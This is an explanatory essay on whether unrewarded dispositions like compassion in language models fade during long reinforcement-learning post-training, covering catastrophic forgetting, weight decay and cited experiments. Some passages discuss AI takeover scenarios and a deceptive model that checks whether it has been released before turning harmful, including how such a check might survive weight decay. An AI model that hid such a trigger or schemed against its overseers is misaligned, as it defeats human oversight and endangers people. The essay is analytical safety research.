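# How unexercised dispositions could fade during long training

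## Why training might change what the reward ignores

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and it learns most of what it can do by predicting human writing. That writing is full of people who comfort, warn and spare one another, so a model that predicts it well also picks up dispositions of that kind, which are tendencies to act or judge in a certain way when the occasion arises. Developers then train the model further, often on tasks scored only by whether it succeeds. Much of this later training neither rewards nor punishes the older dispositions, but they might still fade in at least four ways. This is puzzling because reward strengthens whatever raises the score and weakens whatever lowers it, so we would expect a disposition that does neither to stay the same, however long the training runs.

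A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how much a chosen score would change if that weight went up slightly. The program then moves all the weights a little in the direction that improves the score. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the score is how well the model predicts books, articles, code and forum threads. Predicting this text well takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what each of them believes and wants.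 The paper calls the characters that a model learns to enact in this way personas.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it shapes the model into an assistant or an agent. Some of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The most relevant part here is outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the update makes whatever the model did in the successful ones more probable. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), calls this the major new training stage of 2025 and names maths and code puzzles as typical tasks. He says it gave so much capability for the money that it took over computing power meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size, and the reinforcement learning runs got much longer. A code puzzle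 offers few opportunities for compassion, so a disposition like compassion can now go unused for a long time.

### Why people ask

The question comes from an argument about what powerful AI systems would do with humans if they escaped human control. Some people expect systems that grew out of human text to keep a little kindness, and think a little might be enough for them to keep humans alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a case where AI systems with aims their developers never intended hold all effective power. He estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow their industrial expansion by less than a month and require them to give up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually command. A very weak motive could be enough for them to accept that, although it would do little to prevent killing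 during the takeover itself. He guesses that some such motive is about 85% likely to exist, but that figure combines the system's own care for humans with trade with other parties who want humans kept alive. A commenter under the same post gives about 1% for preferences that come from training, and neither figure is based on a measurement.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks kindness is too contingent to count on. Human kindness came from the details of our ancestry, and a mind with a different history could solve the same social problems another way. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky doubt that AI systems pick up preferences from whatever concepts their training text mentions, which seems to them a human quirk. They also call caring about humans in the right way "a small,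 narrow target", and they mostly expect a stray preference of this kind to disappear once a system starts to reflect on and modify itself. Loss through reflection is separate from loss through training, so a disposition could survive one and not the other.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts more of the hopeful premise. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he traces the niceness of current models to pretraining, which turns observed human behaviour directly into model behaviour. He expects pretraining's influence to shrink as developers select harder for competence, partly because lying and cheating sometimes win. That reason concerns rewards that work against kindness, but in the comments on a later essay, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he describes something closer to fading. He imagines models sealed in a box for what amounts to thousands of years,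 inventing new science with no fresh human text, and says that "the influence of pretraining would get diluted away". Dilution is a metaphor, and whether anything like it happens depends on what millions of updates do to weights that nobody is selecting on.

A kindness so weak that it would spend only a billionth of one's resources has almost no effect on reward, so training applies almost no pressure to remove it or to keep it. The question has some practical urgency because Brazilek and Seawell (2026) report in *Helpfulness Hurts* that post-training degrades compassion values that earlier training had instilled.

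### Two senses of "unexercised"

At the end of pretraining, a model might tend to warn strangers of danger. Later training can leave this tendency unexercised in two different ways.

In one case, which we can call *no occasion*, no training episode contains such an occasion. The model trains only on algebra and sorting algorithms, which involve no strangers and nobody in danger.

In the other case, *no consequence*, occasions do come up, but success does not depend on the response. For example, the task might be to repair a building contractor's schedule, and one of the notes might mention that a courier will go up to the roof on Thursday, after the crew has removed the railing. The checker evaluates only the schedule, so adding a line to warn the courier does not affect whether the model succeeds.

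A behaviour is irrelevant to the reward only if it doesn't change the score, even indirectly. If the run also penalises long answers, the warning slightly lowers the reward because it adds a few words. If the checker is another language model that tends to score considerate replies higher, the warning slightly raises the reward. Over a long run, a small effect like this could matter more than any of the subtler effects, so an experiment on fading has to rule it out first.

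Some well-known results concern rewards that strongly favour particular behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. The model learned to defect against a cooperative opponent. It then behaved more selfishly in tests outside the training task, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. This is good evidence that training on one task can change social behaviour in others, but it is poor evidence about disuse, because the reward favoured betrayal. OpenAI, by contrast, has used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits directly, so training exercises those traits regularly and the question of disuse does not arise.

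### What one update does

A single training step changes the weights by a sum of three terms. Write θ for the list of all the weights and Δθ for the change in one step:

Δθ = η (g − λθ + ξ)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The term g is the reward gradient, the direction that would raise the average reward fastest. The term −λθ is regularisation in its commonest form, weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. The last term, ξ, is sampling noise. The program never sees the true average reward. It estimates the gradient from a limited batch of attempts, and ξ is the error in that estimate, which averages out to zero. (Practical optimisers rescale these terms, but the division into three still helps.)

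The courier example shows why the reward term averages to zero when a behavior has no effect on reward. Suppose the model warns on 30% of the occasions for a warning, and the schedule comes out right half the time whether it warns or not. The simplest update rule works on the log-odds of warning, which rise as warning becomes more probable. A success with a warning raises the log-odds by 0.7 units, a success without one lowers them by 0.3, and a failure leaves them unchanged. Successes with a warning make up 15% of attempts and successes without one make up 35%, so the average upward push is 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 and the average downward push is 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105. These cancel. They would cancel at any other warning rate too, as long as success doesn't depend on warning, because the upward push is proportional to the probability of not warning and the downward push to the probability of warning.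 If no occasion for a warning arises, neither push occurs.

A network's tendencies all come from the same set of weights, so a weight that helps produce the schedule may also help produce the warning. The calculation above treats the tendency to warn as if it could be adjusted on its own.

A network with only two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the problem. Suppose the task score rises with *a* and does not depend on *b*, and the strength of the tendency to warn is *b* − *a*. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 3, the tendency has strength 2. Training raises *a* to 2 because this improves the task score, and the tendency's strength drops to 1, even though the reward never penalised warning. Raising *b* to 4 would have kept the strength at 2 with the same reward, but the reward provides no gradient towards that change. The reward gradient is zero along any direction that changes only the warning,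 but it can be nonzero along directions that improve the task, and moving the weights in those directions can change the warning too.

The direction of the change is also uncertain. If the strength had been *a* + *b*, the same training would have made the model more inclined to warn.

Training changes how real models behave outside the situations it targets. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message, in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to choose and one it tends to avoid, and let the model write the result. Post-training teaches the model to write the assistant's replies, but this text was the user's. In one version, the model wrote the side that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. It leaned the same way across 50 variants, while the pretrained model underneath typically gave each side about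 50%. The preference had spread to text outside the training format, although the experiment does not show which updates spread it.

All four proposed routes of fading fit into the sum.

| Route | Where it enters | No occasion | No consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference from new learning | g, through weights that the task and the disposition share | Can act | Can act |
| Weight decay | −λθ | Can act on weights that no rewarded skill holds up | Same |
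| Random drift | ξ | Only through weights that the training tasks also use | Directly, through chance links between the response and success |
| Competition for representational space | g, as new skills claim room inside the network | Acts most freely | Can act, with more resistance |

The courier example explains the drift row. The two pushes cancel on average, but almost never in a particular batch. If one of four successful attempts includes a warning, the net push is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. If two do, it is 1.4 − 0.6 = +0.8. The model therefore becomes a little less or a little more inclined to warn by chance. Without courier episodes, this source of variation is absent, and only noise from other tasks can affect the disposition.

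Competition for space depends on whether old and new features are active at the same time. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that represents something, such as a person's danger. If no training episode involves danger, a new feature can overlap with that direction without lowering the reward. If episodes keep including couriers on roofs, the danger feature keeps activating, and an overlap may cause errors in the scheduling work. The gradient then favours separating the two features or suppressing the old one.

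Regularisation can also protect a disposition. Some training runs penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. The penalty applies only to text that comes up in training, so it keeps the response to the courier near its old rate but does not directly protect a disposition that this text never brings out.

### Reasons to expect persistence

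Unexercised dispositions may survive because reinforcement learning makes too few updates, or updates that are too small, to erase much. They may also depend on mechanisms that training maintains because other skills use them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks and colleagues describe a disposition that seems to have survived. Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy when they finish a hard piece of debugging. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage this, and they think the model probably carries the habit over from human text. They could have missed an indirect incentive, so the example is only suggestive.

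A disposition can fade in two ways. The model can lose a feature, so that it no longer represents anywhere that the courier is in danger. Or it can lose only the expression of that feature, so that it still represents the danger but the readout (the later computation that turns features into choices) no longer produces a warning.

Loss of expression would be easier to reverse than loss of the features themselves, and there are signs that features mostly last. Marks and colleagues note that tools that split a pretrained model's activity into features typically still work on the same model after post-training. They also warn that these tools may most easily find features carried over from pretraining, and they expect much larger post-training runs to leave models less like their pretrained versions.

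## The case that new learning overwrites old dispositions

Neural networks often lose one ability while learning another. Psychologists using small networks to model human memory encountered this in the late 1980s and called it catastrophic interference, though most people now call it catastrophic forgetting. It is the natural first explanation to consider for how kindness could fade, because it doesn't require anyone to penalise the old ability and researchers have documented it far more thoroughly than any other proposed mechanism.

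In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the seventeen single-digit addition facts that involve a one, such as 1 + 6 and 9 + 1. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it only on the seventeen facts that involve a two. After one round of this training, the network could no longer answer the first set. Its performance fell even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

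McCloskey and Cohen then repeated a memory experiment from 1959, in which people learned one response to each cue and later learned a different response to the same cue. People retained about half of the first list after practicing the second, but the network retained almost none of it after the same amount of practice. They tried more hidden units, other learning rates, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the connections, but none of these solved the problem. When they trained the network on both lists together, it learned both easily, so it had enough room for the two lists and the loss came from the order of training.

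Roger Ratcliff found a similar result in 1990 with networks that had to recognise items they had studied. One trial with new items seriously damaged memory for the old ones, and adding hidden units didn't help. The networks also got worse at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones as they learned more, whereas people get better.

Researchers attributed the forgetting to shared weights. In these networks, each input activates many hidden units and each answer depends on many weights, so training a network on 2 + 5 also changes weights it uses to answer 1 + 5. Robert French argued in 1991 that the amount of forgetting depends on how much old and new inputs activate the same hidden units. The same explanation could apply to a language model.

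### The inner-product rule

The argument becomes precise with a little calculus. Write J for the average reward and d for the strength of a disposition, such as the log-odds that the model warns the courier about the missing railing. Leaving aside weight decay and noise, a training step changes the weights θ by η∇J, where ∇J is the reward gradient g. For a small step, the disposition becomes

d(θ + η∇J) ≈ d(θ) + η ∇d · ∇J

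The last term is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step weakens the disposition if the total is negative, strengthens it if the total is positive, and leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation, if the total is zero. So forgetting requires the two gradients to overlap in the weights, with opposite signs on balance, but the aims don't have to conflict. These changes add up over a long run, so *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats cumulative forgetting as proportional to the average of this inner product over training.

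A network with two weights, both equal to 0.5, illustrates the rule. Its output is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. The old input (1, 1) gives 1.0, which we can treat as a disposition at full strength. A new task then uses only the input (1, 0), for which the network outputs 0.5 and the correct output is 0.

Training lowers the first weight to 0. It leaves the second weight unchanged because the second input is zero, so that weight has no effect on the answer. The weights end at (0, 0.5), and the old input now gives 0.5, half its earlier response, even though this training never included that input.

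The rule predicts this exactly. The gradient of the old response is (1, 1). If the score is minus half the squared error, its gradient at the start is (−0.5, 0), so the inner product of the two gradients is −0.5. With η = 0.1, the first step lowers the old response by 0.05, and later steps bring the total drop to 0.5.

The old and new tasks are compatible, since the weights (0, 1) would give 0 for the new input and 1 for the old one. Training on the new input alone never reaches those weights, because nothing increases the second weight.

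If the correct answer to (1, 0) had been 1, the old response would have grown to 1.5 instead. If the new input had been (1, −1) with a correct answer of 1, the weights would have moved to (1, 0), leaving the old response at 1.0. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal (their inner product is zero), so learning about one doesn't affect the response to the other.

### Rehearsal and protected weights

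Rehearsal, the oldest remedy, mixes some of the old data into the new training. In the two-weight example, the old input has no effect at first because its response is already correct. After one step the first weight is 0.45 and the old response is 0.95, so the old input starts to raise both weights. The new input keeps lowering the first weight, and the second rises to compensate. Training ends at (0, 1), where both responses are correct.

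Rehearsal protects only the behaviours that the rehearsed data bring out, because it works by exercising them. A developer who mixes in general conversation and code may preserve the model's fluency in both, but not its disposition to warn someone who is about to walk onto an unsafe roof, if no rehearsed example calls for such a warning. In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed a variant for cases where the old data are gone, in which the network rehearses its own earlier responses to made-up inputs. This variant also protects a disposition only if some of those inputs bring it out.

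Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, protects weights instead. After the old task, it estimates the importance Fᵢ of each weight from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities react when that weight changes. During the new task it charges a penalty of

(c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the old value of the weight and c sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that the old task barely uses can move freely, while the important ones behave as if springs held them in place.

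The two-weight example shows a limitation of the penalty. Both weights matter equally to the old response, so both get an importance of 1. With c = 1, the first weight stops at 0.25, and the output is 0.75 for the old input and 0.25 for the new one. Both answers are wrong. Weights of (0, 1) would make both right, but the penalty also holds the second weight in place. Someone also has to choose which old behaviour to measure, so a disposition that nobody thought to test gets no deliberate protection.

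### What happens in language models

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the inner-product rule on five language models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They gave each model benchmark questions on general knowledge, medicine, science and common sense, trained it on the questions it got wrong, and then retested it on those it had got right. The largest model learned 28.0% of the general-knowledge questions it had missed and lost 17.5% of those it had got right.

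Yang and colleagues then divided the known questions whose gradients pointed against the training into thirds by the strength of the opposition. The same model lost 36.0% of the questions in the most strongly opposed third and 0.9% in the least. Nearly every combination of model and question set showed a clear gap, though one model lost about as many medical questions in both of these thirds. When the researchers froze every weight that contributed negatively to the inner product, forgetting fell to zero and the models still learned the new answers. These results strongly support the rule. But the old and new questions came from the same set and had the same format and similar content, so their gradients probably overlapped more than those of a coding task and a kind act would.

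In the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, elastic weight consolidation cut the loss of common-sense questions from 19.8% to 8.5% but raised the loss of science questions from 9.3% to 17.2%.

Training on one subject can also make a model forget another. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training a Qwen3 model on medical exam questions lowered its accuracy on grade-school maths by 32.5 percentage points, even though nothing in medicine conflicts with arithmetic. Choosing the training examples by their gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points. Much of the forgetting therefore depended on which examples the model saw.

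These experiments concern correct answers, but a disposition is closer to a habit. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured both. They took seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion weights, that their developers had already trained as assistants. They trained these models further on legal or medical material and compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover what a model can do when prompted well (knowledge, reasoning, reading, other languages), what it does by default (whether it attempts or refuses a request, how much it covers, how long and how decorated its answers are) and how reliably it follows instructions (formats, tools, long conversations, citations). Another language model scored 14 of the 52 measures, and changing the judge altered the results by only about one percentage point.

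One kind of training was supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 example answers, half of them from the legal or medical domain. The table shows each family's average changes from the starting model after the legal version.

| Measure in CapTrack | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3% | −11.3% | Stable |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Attempting underspecified tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% | Not affected |
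| Covering the key points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length and elaboration | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Performance in other languages fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models, while reading comprehension and faithfulness to sources hardly changed. The default behaviours fell furthest overall. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of better and worse answers and uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the model changes. With the amount of data and other settings matched, it caused an average fall of 2.7%, against 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning. However, it made some models refuse unsafe requests less often, by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen. A small test of reinforcement learning gave an average fall of about 4%, which fits other evidence that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

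The supervised runs used no weight decay, so shrinking weights can't explain the changes. Disuse doesn't explain many of them either. Every example answer has a length and a layout, so a model that learns to imitate the examples is trained directly on both. The large falls in the last two rows show that 60,000 examples can replace a default when they train the model on that behavior, but not that a default fades when the examples don't involve it. The loss in other languages is more plausibly a case of disuse, if the training material was mostly in English.

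The experiment also casts doubt on rehearsal. Thede and colleagues had made half of the supervised data general material to preserve broad abilities. When they removed it, some abilities held up better and others worse. Replacing the legal data with a general instruction set didn't reliably help either. The general material came from public instruction sets, though, so the model may have been learning new habits from others' answers as much as practising its own.

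Thede and colleagues found that many models whose default behaviour had changed greatly still performed well when prompted suitably, so the underlying ability had survived. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes something similar inside models after harmless fine-tuning. The models still represented what is unsafe, but the late layers that turn this representation into a refusal were damaged. If the same holds for compassion, interference would first damage the layers that turn the danger feature into a compassionate response, and leave the feature itself in place.

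### How much should gradients overlap?

The main objection to this case is geometric. In a space with n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. A model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion dimensions, so two unrelated gradients would have a cosine of about 0.00001. Learning to sort lists would then barely change the model's tendency to warn people, and the small networks of 1989 would be a poor guide to models of this size.

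*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the idea that new learning overwrites old dispositions. The researchers pretrained language models of several sizes and, every 100 batches, inserted a burst of 100 examples of an artificial task, which was to compare pairs of tokens according to a hidden order. In the neurons most involved in this task, they measured the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient from ordinary text. The cosine averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch in a model with 20 million weights, while in a model with a billion weights it averaged close to zero, with a spread of 0.02. The larger models also retained more of the task between bursts.

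Their explanation is that a large network can learn its common tasks so well that little error remains, so the gradients from those tasks are weak and overwrite little. This is less reassuring for long reinforcement learning, where developers can keep supplying problems that the model still fails. It also matters that the rare task kept coming back, whereas a disposition may never come up again. In a simpler setting, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for varying stretches. Networks of every width retained less of it at the end of training when the gaps were longer, though wide networks lost much less.

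Larger models don't seem to reliably forget less in post-training. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of weights and the amount of forgetting in models with 4 to 80 billion weights. If unrelated updates behaved like random directions, the largest models should have forgotten clearly less.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give two reasons why new training might overwrite an old disposition. First, training updates follow the features and pathways the task uses, so they can repeatedly fall on the few directions that matter to the disposition. Second, gradients change direction as the weights move, so two gradients that start out orthogonal may not stay that way.

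A small example shows how the gradient turns. Suppose the reward is *a* + *ab*, and the disposition depends only on *b* and is intact at *b* = 0. If both weights start at zero, the reward gradient is (1, 0), which points entirely along *a*, so the inner-product rule predicts no effect on the disposition. But once *a* reaches 0.1, the gradient is about (1, 0.1), and *b* begins to move too. Early in training, *b* grows with the square of training time. If the damage grows with the square of *b*, then it grows with the fourth power of training time, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

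Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this fourth-power law. The proof assumes that the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, but they did not measure this because the calculation takes too much compute for large models. The law also covers only the early part of training, so we can't extend it to a run of millions of steps. Their experiments tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm to safety when the final change in the weights overlaps with safety-sensitive directions. This mostly held when they trained all the weights, but failed when they trained only a small add-on. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that a few examples with strongly conflicting gradients are enough to damage safety, but that the damage also occurs without them. That is some evidence that the inner product at the start of training doesn't fully account for the damage.

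### Would the overlap erode a disposition or strengthen it?

No experiment described above measured the inner product between a task reward and concern for others, but we can work out when it should be large. Within one layer of a network, the gradient from a single position in the text is the product of two things: the activity **x** coming into the layer, and a signal **e** that records how much the score would change if each of the layer's outputs changed. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

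(**x**₁ · **x**₂) × (**e**₁ · **e**₂)

and the total adds this up over layers and pairs of positions. The first factor is large when both texts activate the same features. The second is large when both scores depend on the layer's outputs in similar or opposite ways. If either factor is zero, there is no interference at that point.

If training contains only sorting algorithms, the danger feature hardly activates, and the first factor comes mostly from features that are active in almost any text, such as those for grammar or for answering a request. The overlap should be small, but it won't be zero, and it will be present at every step. If training includes the builder's schedule with its note about the courier, the danger feature is active and the first factor can be large. A disposition that comes up without affecting the reward may therefore be more exposed to interference than one that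 never comes up.

Whether training makes a warning more or less likely depends on what else the task rewards. If the model repairs schedules more successfully when it notices clashes between notes, training strengthens the step from "the railing is gone" and "someone is going onto the roof" to "this is a problem", and the model should become more likely to warn the courier. If it succeeds more often when it ignores notes that don't affect the schedule, or stops as soon as the schedule is finished, training on the same task would make a warning less likely.

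General habits like thoroughness, brevity and sticking to the task may therefore matter more than anything specific to compassion. For example, a model that learns to write much shorter answers probably becomes less likely to include a warning, even if it is as concerned for the courier as before.

One reason to expect erosion is that when a behaviour is already at its best, changing the weights can leave it the same or make it worse, but can't improve it. Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts out this way on the behaviour they study. A tendency to warn people 30% of the time isn't at its best, so unrelated training could make the warnings more or less frequent. If caring about humans in the right way is a small target, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, almost any disturbance may make that kind of care worse. A crude reluctance to let people get hurt seems more like the 30% tendency.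 Interference might strengthen it as easily as weaken it, unless most long training runs reward habits that weaken it, such as brevity.

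## The case that weight decay shrinks what the reward does not maintain

Interference can strengthen or weaken a disposition, but weight decay always pushes weights towards zero. The reward gradient counteracts this only for weights that help with the task, so a long enough run should shrink the rest to almost nothing, along with any disposition that depends on them.

### The half-life of an idle weight

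Language models usually train with AdamW, a variant of an optimiser called Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It moves the weight by η m/√v, so a weight with tiny gradients and a weight with huge ones take steps of similar size. AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, also shrinks each weight separately from this step:

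θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η m/√v

(The minus sign is there because the gradients here belong to the loss, a score that training lowers.)

If a weight receives no gradient, the last term is zero and a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of the weight remains after n steps. The weight halves in (ln 2)/(ηλ), or about 0.69/(ηλ), steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, which is plausible for pretraining, the half-life is about 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, 5% of the weight would be left.

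The learning rate usually changes during a run, so the total shrinkage depends on the sum of ηλ over all the steps. Decay almost stops when the learning rate approaches zero, and the much smaller learning rates common in reinforcement learning lengthen the half-life in proportion. Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula does not multiply λ by the base learning rate, so their values of λ are not comparable with the 0.1 above. In their experiments on image classifiers, the best decay per step was smaller in longer runs. If developers follow the same pattern with language models, a longer run will shrink idle weights less than its length suggests.

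### The older penalty

Before AdamW, most software added an L2 penalty to the loss, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of this penalty is λθ, so in plain gradient descent it has the same effect as weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that the two differ in Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they would under AdamW.

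This makes an idle weight shrink much faster. Its only gradient comes from the penalty, so m is about λθ and √v is about λ|θ|. Dividing m by √v cancels both λ and the size of the weight, leaving a step of about η towards zero, however weak the penalty. At that speed, a weight of 0.02 would lose half its size in about 33 steps instead of 23,000. In practice it takes a little longer, because v still reflects earlier steps, when the weight was larger. Noise from other tasks also slows the shrinkage by increasing v.

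Under the L2 penalty, a model could quickly lose whatever it stopped using. AdamW shrinks busy and idle weights at the same slow rate, and it is the standard choice for large language models. The models trained with it include OLMo-7B and Llama 3 405B, whose forgetting Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

### How long a lesson lasts

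Weight decay shrinks everything that training adds to a weight, as well as the weight's starting value. Each later step multiplies an earlier update by (1 − ηλ), so the weight change from a lesson that never recurs decays with its own half-life.

Bordt and colleagues tested whether a model that had seen benchmark questions during pretraining would still benefit from them at the end. They showed a model with 124 million weights some questions up to 144 times each, early in a long run. They then continued training on ordinary text, up to five times the amount recommended by a common rule of about 20 tokens per weight. By then the model did no better on the questions it had seen than on new ones. In OLMo-7B, four exposures to each question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87% of that gain.

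The forgetting was faster than the accumulated decay, so decay limited how long a lesson could last but can't have been the only cause. Bordt and colleagues found that exposure to new data mattered, which suggests that interference caused some of the forgetting. They estimated from the training settings alone that Llama 3 405B and many other models have forgotten the data from the start of their training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models pretrained with more weight decay had a smaller advantage on their training text over unseen text, which offers some support for the role of decay.

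An exam question is much narrower than a disposition, though. People comfort and warn one another throughout the pretraining text, so the model keeps relearning those habits even if it forgets each story. Weight decay can only start to weaken them once post-training stops providing such examples.

### Hidden checks and simple goals

Some people who work on AI alignment have hoped that weight decay would remove dangerous behaviour that training never triggers. The forum post *Training Trace Priors* considers a model that checks whether it has been released and turns harmful only if it has. The check never comes out true in training, so the post proposes penalising parts of the network that rarely activate. A commenter suggested that ordinary weight decay might be enough, as a "use it or lose it" rule. No gradient stops weights from shrinking to zero if they contribute nothing to the training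 score.

If weight decay weakens a hidden plan to betray people, it should equally weaken a kindness that training never exercises, such as a tendency to warn couriers about missing railings, because nothing in the rule distinguishes the two.

The post's author doubted that it would work, because the check could involve every weight in the network in some way. The commenter answered that any part that didn't help with the task would still shrink. The author then suggested that the check might run in a different part of the network each time, so that no particular weights were idle. But the network would need extra machinery to move the check around, and the commenter couldn't see why training would build or keep it.

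The author replied that the check could move around without any special machinery. A network might learn to act as an interpreter, with a series of similar units that each execute one line of an internal program. If the program contains loops, the number of steps before the check depends on the input, so different units carry it out on different inputs. All of those units stay in use because they also execute other lines of the program.

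This protects the units that execute the program, but it may not protect the check. The network has to store the check somewhere as a line of the program, and if that line never affects the output, training does nothing to maintain the weights that store it. Kindness could fade in the same way. A model could remain able to follow the rule "if someone is in danger, warn them" while the stored rule decays.

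Another comment under the post poses a bigger problem for the idea. A network that has only seen sums such as 3 + 7 may solve 10 + 2 with the same procedure, so a behaviour that never appeared in training can work without relying on idle weights. If a model warns the courier because it generally points out problems, and its tasks reward pointing out problems, there are no separate weights for decay to shrink.

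A related forum argument is that weight decay makes a network simpler wherever this doesn't harm its training performance, so a model's goals should drift towards ones it can represent more simply. That would change the hidden aims of a deceptive model, but it would also push a perfectly aligned model towards a simple proxy for what its developers wanted. The intuition came partly from grokking, in which a small network discards memorised answers after finding a general rule.

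Critics in a similar discussion doubted that decay would turn a goal of making paperclips into a goal of making staples, even if the second were simpler. One pointed out that pretrained models already represent many kinds of high-level concepts. A goal that only has to refer to one of them needs little extra structure, so many goals might be simple enough to be stable. Supporters of the decay argument thought that even a small penalty would add up over a very large number of updates.

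Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simple". Decay reduces the sum of the squared weights, which is different from the length of a description. Suppose one weight of 1 produces a response of strength 1. A hundred weights of 0.01 can together produce the same response, but their squares sum to 0.01 instead of 1. Decay favours the second arrangement, although most people would call the first one simpler. A proxy that is easy to describe may need larger weights than the original goal, in which case decay would favour the original.

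The argument also holds only if training rewards something the proxy can do. If post-training rewarded warnings only on building sites, a link from "roof" to "warn" that needs only small weights might replace a general concern for people in danger. But decay would shrink the proxy too if post-training never rewarded warnings.

### How much support a weight needs

A weight doesn't have to be very useful to the task to survive weight decay. Under AdamW, a weight θ stays where it is when the average of m/√v is as large as λθ and pushes the other way. For a weight of 0.02 and a λ of 0.1, that is 0.002, so a gradient that averages one five-hundredth of its typical size is enough to maintain the weight if the average keeps pointing the same way. A disposition that uses the same weights as a rewarded skill therefore seems well protected from decay.

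However, a disposition can fade even when the rewarded task needs every weight the disposition uses. Suppose the task requires two weights, *a* and *b*, to add up to 2, and the strength of a disposition is *a* − *b*. The weights start at 2 and 0, so the disposition has strength 2. Any pair that adds up to 2 gets the same reward, but weight decay pulls the weights toward the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 1 and 1. The reward gradient raises both weights equally whenever their sum drops, so it does not maintain the difference between them. After one half-life the weights are about 1.5 and 0.5 and the disposition has strength 1, and it eventually disappears.

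If the disposition had depended on *a* + *b*, the reward would have preserved it. The reward maintains a combination of weights, so we would need to know how much the disposition depends on that same combination.

Dispositions also depend on several steps in a row. Suppose one weight activates the danger feature and a second turns it into a warning, so the warning's strength is the product of the two. If scheduling work keeps the first weight in use, the warning halves when the second weight halves. If both are idle, it falls to a quarter in the same time, and with three idle weights it falls to an eighth. A disposition that relies entirely on idle weights would fade fastest, while one that shares its features with useful skills would lose only the weights that turn those features into behavior.

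### Decay that depends on use

Ordinary weight decay shrinks weights regardless of how useful they are. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) treats decay as a way to clear out old knowledge and gives each weight its own decay rate. Its method, FADE, adjusts these rates after every example to reduce the next prediction error. The paper writes the shrinking factor as (1 − λ), without the learning rate, so λ is the fraction of a weight that decay removes at each step, and the weight's memory lasts roughly 1/λ steps.

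In the first test of FADE, a learner predicted a number from twenty inputs. Only five inputs mattered, and every twenty steps the effect of one of them reversed. The decay rate settled at about 0.9 for the weights on the fifteen irrelevant inputs, so they lost 90% of their size at each step. For the relevant weights it settled at about 0.02, a half-life of about 34 steps. FADE's average error was 1.65, compared with 2.73 for the best single decay rate and 3.63 without decay.

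The irrelevant inputs were present at every step and never helped, and FADE removed their weights almost at once. These inputs resemble a disposition that comes up in training without affecting the reward, such as the warning in the courier example. A language model trained with FADE could lose such a disposition far sooner than it would under AdamW.

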